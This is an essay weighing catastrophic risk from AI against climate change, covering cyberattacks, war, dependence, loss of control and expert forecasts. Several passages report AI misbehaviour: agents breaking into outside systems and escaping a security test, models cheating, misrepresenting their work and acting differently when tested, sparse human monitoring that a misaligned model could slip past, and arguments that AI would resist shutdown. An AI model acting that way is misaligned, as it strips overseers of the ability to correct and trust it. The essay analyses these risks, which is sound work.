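AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of business and government systems across the United States and Australia, according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). People also use agents for deliberate attacks. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) describes a Chinese state-sponsored operation to steal data from technology companies, financial institutions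 and government agencies, in which AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work.

A global catastrophe would require far more than break-ins and stolen data. Attackers would have to cut off power, water or transport in many countries at once, and keep them cut off until people ran out of food and medicine. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center define a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. In October 2026, they still described the first such attack as a future event. The threshold for a global catastrophe, 10% of the world's population or about 800 million deaths, is 16 million times the 50-person threshold.

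The danger depends partly on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that many hospitals and city halls can't afford full-time security staff. But it predicts that defenders will have the advantage overall, because cheap AI programming lets companies fix flaws without giving up work on new features. Stephen Casper, one of the Belfer researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that developers can make a model very secure by using all the available safeguards. He expects the worst attacks to involve poorly protected models, or models that anyone can download.

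An attack that kills people by disabling a hospital or a water system seems quite plausible. One that kills hundreds of millions seems much less likely, because repairs would have to fail in many countries for a long time. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* puts attacks on infrastructure among "crisis risks", which could cause panic and deaths but would not end civilisation.

### War and nuclear escalation

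The possible scale of a nuclear war is much less uncertain, because the weapons already exist, but it is unclear how much AI adds to the chance that someone uses them.

AI is already used in warfare. Anthropic has disclosed that Iran used the company's AI to attack American ships, according to GZERO Media, and an AI-guided drone killed three civilians in Ukraine. People had started the fighting in both cases, and neither is evidence that AI can widen a war against commanders' wishes.

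The danger from military AI is inferred, and it comes partly from speed. If two armies let automated systems decide when to return fire, a false alarm could lead to a serious exchange before any commander had time to check the alarm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that an arms race in military AI makes the world less safe. Leaving the race would also be hard because, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a state that removed AI from its armed forces would endanger its own security.

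AI could also cause a war by making a country afraid of falling behind. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper co-written by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warns that rapid AI progress could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. A rival that saw this coming might threaten or launch an attack while it still could. This could happen without the AI malfunctioning, and even if it were less powerful than the rival believed. Chan and colleagues also say the danger might not grow, because new capabilities may spread quickly to other countries and some may help defenders more than attackers.

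Nobody has measured how much AI or warming changes the probability of nuclear war. AI has the more direct connection, because armies can build it into weapons and command systems, and that is a reason to suspect that it adds more risk.

### Gradual dependence followed by failure

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, told Harlan about a slower route to catastrophe, in which people go on automating more and more until everything is automated, and then something breaks. This could happen without anyone attacking anything or any AI system seeking control. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) examines a very different danger, in which AI does something like taking over the world and killing everyone.

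*Superintelligence Strategy* explains how dependence on AI could reinforce itself. Once AI sets the pace of business, companies need more AI to keep up. People who no longer do a job lose the skill to do it. Switching the systems off would also do more harm every year, because more livelihoods would depend on them.

A failure does more damage when many companies rely on the same system. Suppose, for illustration, that ten regional power companies use ten different control systems, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01 to the tenth power, which is practically zero. If all ten companies use the same system, the chance is 1%. The maize trade is similarly vulnerable to harvests failing in all the main exporters at once.

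The failure might build gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a series of smaller disruptions that weaken economies and governments until one more shock causes a collapse they cannot recover from.

Growing dependence on AI is best documented at the AI companies themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person, which gives the company a strong reason to remove people from the process. Companies have also acknowledged that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. But AI companies adopt AI faster than almost anyone else, so their experience is weak evidence about power grids or food supplies.

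Smaller failures would probably come first. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, considers several very plausible, including a faulty update to self-driving cars and an AI-assisted cyberattack that grounds airlines around the world, according to Rzeczpospolita's *„Moment Hindenburga”. Znany naukowiec ostrzega przed wyścigiem AI*. He compares them to the burning of the Hindenburg in 1937, which killed 36 people and ended worldwide interest in airships. Such a disaster could make Baum's scenario less likely by making people more cautious before they had automated everything.

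Dependence on AI would become an existential risk only if the loss were permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing work to machines is not enough, because people may keep the power to reverse the decision and the means to replace a failed system. The scenario would also take time to develop, so it hardly matters in a comparison that ends in 2030 but could matter a great deal in one that ends in 2100.

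### The argument for loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. The main argument that this could happen has four steps:

1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research.
2. Better AI then produces still better AI, so capability rises very quickly.
3. The new systems have goals that differ from what their developers intended.
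4. People fail to notice the problem, or notice it and cannot correct it.

The first step, automating AI research, is well under way. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. The second increase matters more because a person can let AI write all the code and still direct the research.

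The best AI systems can now finish AI research tasks that take an expert hours or days, up from tasks that take seconds in 2023. The length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continued, AI that can do eight-hour tasks today could do 512-hour tasks, or about three months of full-time work, in 18 months. The trend may not last. OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging problems that the company's experienced researchers could solve.

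A company could run many copies of an AI system that did research as well as an expert. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's existing computers could do the work of at least several million top researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. The copies would improve the software, and better software would let the same computers run more copies or more capable ones. If this compressed years of progress into months or less, it would be an "intelligence explosion".

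The main force working against it is that new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues weigh the two effects in a simple model in which AI does all the research and nothing else holds it back:

growth rate of software quality ∝ *A*^(λ − β)

Here *A* is the quality of the software, λ measures how much extra research labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if λ is smaller. Historical data give average estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β.

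Software improvements now double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. In the model, each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. The table compares that result with two less favourable cases.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 (average estimate) | 24% shorter than the last | 1.4 years |
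| 0 | The same as the last | 3.4 years |
| −0.39 | 31% longer than the last | 12.6 years |

The data don't rule out slowing growth. They come from three fields of AI research, and the plausible range for two of these includes values of λ below β, although only one range extends as far as the last row. The estimates may also be too high, because companies were adding computers rapidly at the time and some of the apparent gains from better software may have come from the extra hardware.

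Other obstacles could slow progress even if λ exceeds β. Experiments may need more computing power as models grow, some research tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. The second step is therefore possible but unproven. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that present productivity gains are too small to set off an intelligence explosion.

Developers train AI by rewarding something they can measure, which may not be quite what they want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of a simple system that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head.

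Far more advanced systems still have related problems, sometimes cheating on tasks, disobeying instructions and misrepresenting their work. Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to have bad goals. The evidence for imperfect goals is therefore strong, but it does not show that those goals would lead a system to harm people on a large scale.

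**Failed correction.** People already review only a tiny share of AI activity. Anthropic's automated monitors flag one or two of every thousand records of it, or about 100,000 a week. Staff read about 50 of those, which is at most about one in a million of all records. Pistillo and colleagues fear that a system with bad goals could pass them on by interfering with the training or testing of its successor. They expect this danger to grow as AI takes over decisions as well as work. People still set the broad direction of research and decide when to release a model.

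In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a security test hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues treat the hack as a warning that AI can escape human oversight, while Hattiangadi and colleagues treat it as the predictable result of OpenAI's poor supervision of models it had trained to persist.

### Whether the expectation of general AI is baseless

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Hattiangadi and colleagues, six academics including the computer scientists Gerardo Schneider and Julian Togelius, say there is no basis for expecting companies to build it soon. They argue that Chan and colleagues never specify how much progress would be enough to cause an intelligence explosion. They say progress might stall for lack of hardware, data or a breakthrough in cognitive science.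 They also ask why machines should be able to design something more intelligent than people when people themselves don't know how.

That last question now carries much less weight, because AI has begun to solve problems that its makers could not solve. In December 2026, a month after Hattiangadi and colleagues published their article, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in the mathematics of shapes. According to GeekRadar, the main proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. AI has also found better solutions than human experts to one research problem in AI safety. It is no longer reasonable to assume that AI can discover only what people already know how to find.

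The point about bottlenecks still holds. AI has advanced especially quickly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can rapidly check answers. Chan and colleagues accept that progress in fields such as biology may depend on slower, more expensive experiments. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't guarantee general intelligence, and nobody has a precise plan for reaching it.

This makes the arrival of AGI uncertain, but Hattiangadi and colleagues conclude that any rational estimate of the chance of an AI apocalypse must be minuscule. They would need evidence that a bottleneck is almost certain to stop progress to support that, and they offer none. They also overstate the claim they are answering when they say that Chan and colleagues predict full automation of AI research by 2028. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will complete projects lasting months by mid-2028,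 and they say that full automation within a few years deserves to be taken seriously.

AI agents can be unsafe without having the intentions of a human employee. Hattiangadi and colleagues are right that agents lack such intentions, and that words such as "rogue" can shift blame from a company to its software. The two sceptics in Breakthrough Journal also doubt that AI acts of its own volition, but they point out that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous or self-aware.

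Even if they are right about AGI, their claim that climate change is the real existential risk needs its own evidence. They argue that the race to build AGI could bring forward a climate tipping point, but data centres' projected emissions would add only about a hundredth of a degree of warming by 2100. They also don't explain how warming would end humanity or cause a collapse it could not recover from.

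### Whether the industry imposed the story

Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objects more to how the debate is framed than to any particular probability. He argues that AI companies have taught the public to see their founders as geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand. Journalists, he says, then treat the companies' employees as the natural experts on whether AI will kill everyone, and rarely ask where their claims come from.

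There are good reasons for this suspicion. Four of the 22 people who wrote the paper on an intelligence explosion list an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. Much of the evidence on automated research comes from the companies, which choose what to publish and how to measure it. Companies preparing to sell shares to the public may benefit if their products sound powerful. GZERO Media adds that calls for a slowdown may suit them too, because they are struggling to finance and build enough data centres. But if self-interest can explain both boasts and calls for restraint, we can't use it to identify which of a company's statements are false.

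The idea that AI could cause a catastrophe did not come only from companies with something to sell, so the claim that the industry imposed it is too strong. Ball himself traces similar warnings to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. They could all be wrong about the danger.

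Some of the evidence on AI progress also doesn't depend on trusting a company. Anyone with the right software can check a proof written in Lean, whoever produced it. But outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's statement that AI leads 26% of its research work. Ball's objection is therefore a good reason to demand independent measurements of automated research, but little reason to doubt that AI has become much more capable.

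### Whether capable systems seek power

Many arguments about loss of control use an idea called instrumental convergence. Money and computing power would help an AI system achieve almost any goal, so systems with very different goals might all try to acquire them. A system with almost any goal might also resist being switched off, since it couldn't pursue that goal once it stopped running.

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that a capable system would therefore pursue it regardless of the consequences. Money would help most people achieve their goals, yet few rob banks, because they also care about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on the much stronger claim that many AI systems would permanently disempower humanity to gain power.

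Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support part of the argument mathematically in 2021. In a simplified example, an AI system can switch itself off or stay on, and staying on lets it choose between two other outcomes, A and B. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes, and switching off has the highest value in only two of them. In this sense, staying on is the better choice for most goals.

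Thorstad replies that developers don't choose goals by shuffling values at random. Training makes some goals far more likely than others, so we can learn little about a real system's goals by counting the possible ones. He also imagines replacing the single "off" outcome with a large set of harmless ones, such as counting sheep. With ten harmless outcomes and two others, a harmless one would have the highest value in ten out of twelve cases. The same counting method would then imply that most AI systems would choose something harmless.

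The progress of 2026 doesn't answer this objection. Solving a hard problem shows that a system is capable, but not that it wants power. The mathematics doesn't establish that capable systems will usually try to take power from people, and no known incident involved an attempt to disempower humanity.

Thorstad's reassurance about present systems is less convincing. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. A good answer to a question is weak evidence of how a system will behave during days of unsupervised work. Thorstad also notes that many known examples of AI learning the wrong goal involve very simple systems. But Pistillo and colleagues report that advanced agents have tried to hack government websites and outside companies, so advanced systems can behave dangerously too.

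Loss of control also doesn't require most AI systems to seek power. Anthropic alone had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and a rare failure could matter if it affected an agent with enough access. That agent would still have to overcome human resistance and other safeguards. Gradual dependence on AI and deliberate misuse of it don't require any system to seek power.

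### From lost control to extinction

Even if all four steps in the argument occurred, people would lose control of some AI systems but would not necessarily die. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer, who studies emerging technologies at RAND, calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because they rely on assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as routes to extinction. They found that all three required human action and that anyone attempting them would face major obstacles.

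The need for human action provides some protection today, but that protection could weaken as people connect AI to more weapons, laboratories and essential services. It also does little to prevent war, because states already have people ready to launch their weapons. It is harder to rebut Vermeer's other point, that better performance in mathematics or programming is almost no evidence of whether an AI system could kill every group of people on Earth, including those in remote places. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would face fewer obstacles, because it could happen even if most people survived and eventually regained control.

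## Judging the forecasts of catastrophe

Climate scientists can calculate a good part of the danger they warn about. Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* divides the calculation into how much carbon people will emit, how much warming that carbon will cause, and how much damage the warming will do. The warming estimate is based on physics and a long record of measurements, and new evidence can change it. When Ord wrote *The Precipice* (2020), the IPCC thought that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with about a one-in-six chance of more. It has since narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4 °C and put the chance of exceeding 5 °C at 5%. By that estimate, the 18% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C that Kemp and colleagues cite looks too high. Ord counts the change as a fall in existential risk, because much of the risk came from the hottest possibilities.

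The third step is far less certain. No model covers every step from temperature to the end of civilisation, so even a climate forecast depends on judgement once it reaches extinction. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe depend on judgement almost from the start. Chan and colleagues have an equation for how fast software might improve, but nobody has one for whether an AI system will have dangerous goals or whether people could stop it. The numbers quoted for AI are therefore mostly opinions, and their value depends on who gave them, what question they were asked, and how the answers were combined.

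### Ord's odds

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in 10 from AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics, one in 10,000 from natural pandemics, and one in six from all causes together. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports that he puts the chance at about one in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war, and thinks either is far more likely to kill billions of people than to end humanity.

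By Ord's estimates, AI is therefore 100 times as dangerous as climate change. He warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If his AI figure were three times too high and his climate figure three times too low, AI would still be 11 times as dangerous. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* calls a factor of three surprisingly precise for such a subject and suggests, half in jest, that 10 to 50 might be more accurate. If the AI figure were ten times too high and the climate figure ten times too low, the two risks would be equal, at 1% each.

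Some critics give much lower estimates. Fodor puts the AI risk at 0.0005%, 20,000 times lower than Ord's figure. *Critical Review of The Precipice* considers the reply that AI would deserve more attention even if the risk were much lower, but argues that the size of the risk still matters because Ord's central claim is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period.

By Ord's odds, engineered pandemics are more than 300 times as likely as natural ones to end humanity's prospects. This supports people who worry more about laboratories than about spillover. But the odds don't show how much of the engineered risk comes from AI, or how much of the natural risk comes from warming.

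### The 2022 tournament

Ord's forecasts are one person's views, but the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts. From June to October, participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and revised them. The institute offered prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. It could not wait until 2100 to award the prizes, so for distant dates it rewarded participants who correctly predicted what the others would say.

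A summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute gives the superforecasters' median answers. Catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that the population falls below 5,000. Ord's figures are for a slightly longer period and also cover permanent collapse or tyranny.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ord, existential catastrophe |
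|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Climate change | No figure | No figure | 0.1% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 16.7% |

The AI experts were much more worried. Their median forecast was a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction, though only about 30 people answered. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.01%.

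The superforecasters ranked the causes of extinction differently from the causes of catastrophe. They thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone. They also thought natural pathogens were slightly more likely than engineered ones to cause a catastrophe, but much less likely to cause extinction. The tournament can therefore support the view that nature is the likelier source of a terrible pandemic or the view that people are, depending on whether "terrible" means catastrophe or extinction.

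The tournament's published results can't be used to rank climate change against AI, because they contain no odds of a climate catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* lists the global risks covered as nuclear weapons, biology and AI. The climate questions were about global temperature and the progress of technologies such as solar power and carbon capture. The superforecasters expected 2.6 °C of warming by 2100, close to UNEP's projection if countries keep their pledges, but they did not estimate how many people it would kill.

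The missing figure for climate change can't be worked out reliably by subtraction, because medians don't have to add up and the institute asked about pathogens in a separate survey. The four causes in the table add up to about 8%, and the superforecasters put the total risk of catastrophe at 9%, which would leave about one percentage point for everything else, including climate change. The same subtraction for extinction would leave about half a percentage point, more than the superforecasters gave AI. If that were climate change's share, climate change would be the leading cause of extinction, which nothing else in the tournament suggests.

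### A climate forecast, and the average that reverses it

Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022) asked superforecasters whether climate change would be a cause of human extinction. Climate change counted as a cause if extinction would not have happened without it, even if the direct cause was something else, such as a war. The combined estimate was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2300.

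The tournament's superforecasters gave AI a median chance of 0.38% of causing extinction by 2100, the median being the middle answer when all the answers are in order. Almost all the answers about climate change lay between 0 and 1%, and the median of those was 0.00055%, or about one in 180,000. By these medians, AI is nearly 700 times as likely as climate change to cause extinction. The 1% figure for climate change is higher than AI's 0.38% because it is a combined figure, which a few high answers can pull up.

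The forecasts for 2300 show how far apart the two kinds of average can be. Of the 26 people who answered, 21 gave between 0 and 1%, with a median of 0.05%. Four gave between 2 and 5%, and one gave 55%. Suppose each of the 21 had said exactly 0.05%, and each of the four 3.5%:

mean = (21 × 0.05 + 4 × 3.5 + 55) ÷ 26 ≈ 2.7%

| How the answers are combined | Chance of extinction by 2300 |
|---|---|
| Mean of all 26 | 2.7% |
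| Mean without the highest answer | 0.6% |
| Median of all 26 | 0.05% |

The mean is close to the 3% that Good Judgment published, and more than three-quarters of it comes from one person.

The mean gives some weight to a respondent who might be the only one of the 26 to understand the danger, whose view the median does not reflect. But the mean also allows one careless answer to outweigh 25 careful ones. We have to use the same method for both risks, and only the median is available for both. The median estimates rate AI as far more likely than climate change to cause extinction.

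The climate project is less helpful on catastrophes short of extinction. *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change*, a short summary of the results, reports that almost all the superforecasters thought catastrophic harm quite possible and saw some chance of billions of deaths, but it gives no probability for deaths on that scale. The same forecasters expected crop yields to keep rising, so they clearly did not expect global famine.

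One forecaster's calculation is more informative than the group's 1%. The forecaster first estimated the chance of extinction from each of several causes, including 1% for AI and 0.1% each for nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and then guessed how often climate change would play an essential part. For example, the guess was 10% for extinctions caused by nuclear war but only 1% for those caused by AI. Added together, the contributions put climate change's share at about 0.05%. By this estimate, extinction is about 20 times as likely to come from AI as from climate change, and about a fifth of climate change's share consists of AI catastrophes that warming helped to cause.

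### The Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report the highest recent estimates for AI in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Between September and November 2025, 272 AI experts from 37 countries considered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

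The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level if companies and governments took no new precautions. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, affordable precautions, they still gave five risks a chance above 10% and all 24 a chance above 5%.

The tournament's AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, much lower than these figures, mostly because the two studies define "catastrophic" differently. In the Delphi study, a harm was catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The tournament's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people.

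An example shows how one person could believe both sets of numbers. Take the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and suppose that half of it represents financial or political damage with few deaths. That leaves a 10.5% chance of more than a million deaths. If such disasters followed the pattern that Marani and colleagues found in epidemics, fewer than one in 100 of them would kill 800 million:

10.5% × 800^(−0.71) ≈ 0.09%

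This lies between the tournament superforecasters' 0.01% and the AI experts' 0.35%. The superforecasters thought extinction by 2030 was about a hundredth as likely as catastrophe, which would make the chance of extinction about 0.0009%, or one in 110,000. Nobody knows whether AI disasters would follow the pattern of epidemics, but the example shows that the probability can be alarming at one threshold and tiny at another.

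The Delphi study's threshold for catastrophe is so low that climate change more or less meets it already. Human-caused warming contributes to roughly 200,000 heat deaths a year, or about a million over five years.

The 18 risks cannot be added together either. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against that conclusion, because the risks overlap and would probably occur together.

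Some of the estimates also look too high even for the low threshold. The experts gave environmental harm from AI a 12% chance of becoming catastrophic even with precautions. Data centres' emissions are far too small to kill a million people by 2030, so the experts must have been thinking of financial losses or damage to nature, or else overestimated the danger. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are not proven forecasters, that some put themselves forward, and that they rated only their own subjects, which may be the ones that worry them most. The study also reports means, which a few very high estimates can raise.

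### How the forecasts have turned out

No one can yet score a forecast for 2100, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. The participants expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this result a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

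The participants also expected climate technology to improve faster than it did. In 2024, machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50. The participants' errors on both AI and climate therefore made the future look safer.

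Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did far better than the public, but neither beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends.

A later check found the same result for AI. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Forecasts about mathematics were much further off. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems,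 until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them in September 2026.

Todd, who is also a forecaster, had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. He chose which forecasts to compare, so his comparison is less systematic than the institute's. It also shows that he and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth, so people can underestimate what AI will be able to do without underestimating how quickly it will change the world.

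### Progress and extinction are different questions

The tournament's data give little reason to trust the AI experts' 3% over the superforecasters' 0.38%, even though the experts were less wrong about AI. The institute found no consistent relationship between how accurate people were on the 38 questions and how much long-term risk they expected.

A person who correctly predicts AI progress can still be wrong about whether it would lead to extinction. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. So even if the superforecasters fully corrected their mistake about the speed of AI, their estimate would still be well below that of the experts, who would have raised theirs too.

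The institute later brought together 22 people with extreme views and had them study each other's arguments for 50 to 100 hours. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says the two sides moved little. They hardly disagreed about AI progress. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. The best short-term test anyone found would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

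Much of the disagreement between the sceptics and the worried group was about timing. The sceptics put the chance of extinction or a comparably terrible outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%. People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe in the next few decades may therefore still consider it a serious long-term risk.

Forecasting improves when people quickly learn whether they were right. Before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) pointed out that existential risk offers very slow feedback and few good short-term substitutes. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with much shorter horizons than 2100, which is more than 70 years away. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 finding that superforecasters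 could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away.

AI forecasters now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions and may soon make good forecasts cheap, but they don't yet solve this problem. Estimates of added risk need conditional forecasts, which answer questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI was markedly worse at these when the institute tested it about a year earlier. It has probably improved since, but nobody has shown by how much. AI forecasters also have no more past extinctions to learn from than people do.

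### Who answers, and how the question is put

**Selection.** People who agree to spend months discussing global catastrophe are not typical of their professions. About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has treated AI as a leading danger for years. More than half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that the experts who signed up were unusually open to strange ideas, which would raise their estimates.

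Selection can bias the superforecasters too. They became superforecasters by doing well on questions about politics and economics, where expecting nothing dramatic to happen is usually right. That habit would mislead them in a year when a catastrophe happened.

Public debate adds a further selection effect, because alarming numbers spread the most. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and that Elon Musk has put the chance of "annihilation" at 20%. Hubinger knows the technology well, but his estimate is more than three times what the tournament's AI experts gave for the rest of the century.

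Incentives also matter. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. Neither side changed the other's mind much in four months of discussion.

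People who are unsure of a number tend to stay close to any number the question suggests, an effect called anchoring. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. People given a percentage scale seem to choose numbers like 1 or 5 even when they only mean "very unlikely". An employee of the institute thought that superforecasters and experts would be less affected, because they are used to probabilities or had already settled on a view. That is plausible, but even a hundredth of the effect would be a factor of 10,000, which could change how these risks rank.

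**Very small probabilities.** Karger says that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, and few people have any feel for the difference between that and one in 10,000. Rounding can also badly distort the mean of such small numbers. If 99 people out of 100 believed the risk was one in a million and the last rounded it up to 1%, the mean would be about one in 10,000, roughly 100 times what the other 99 believed.

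People who expected more danger from AI also tended to expect more from nuclear weapons and disease, so their answers may partly reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is. Comparing one group's figure for AI with another group's figure for climate change may therefore partly compare the groups' temperaments. Using the same person's estimates for both risks avoids this problem, but only a few people have published both. Ord's estimates make AI 100 times as dangerous as climate change, and the Good Judgment forecaster's make it about 20 times as dangerous. Both comparisons are for outcomes at or near extinction. The tournament and the climate project do not provide a comparable pair of figures for the death of a tenth of humanity.

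## Putting both risks on one scale

Comparing a small chance of human extinction with a steady toll of heat deaths requires a unit that covers both. In October 2026, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health tried to provide one by measuring AI, climate change and 15 other threats in years of healthy life. Its 35 members, working under the medical journal The Lancet, came from health, economics, security, governance and technology. AI's figure is more than five times climate change's, but the gap depends heavily on whose estimate of the odds of extinction goes into it.

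### How the Commission chose its threats

The Commission first focused on conflict, climate change and pandemics and later widened its search, according to *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity's survival by 2100* (2026). Its co-chair, Christopher Murray, directs the University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which forecasts disease around the world.

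The members reviewed hundreds of threats and kept those that could cause the loss of more than a billion years of healthy life by 2100 and that governments could realistically reduce. Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026) gives the full list, which includes smoking, air pollution, childhood malnutrition and income inequality.

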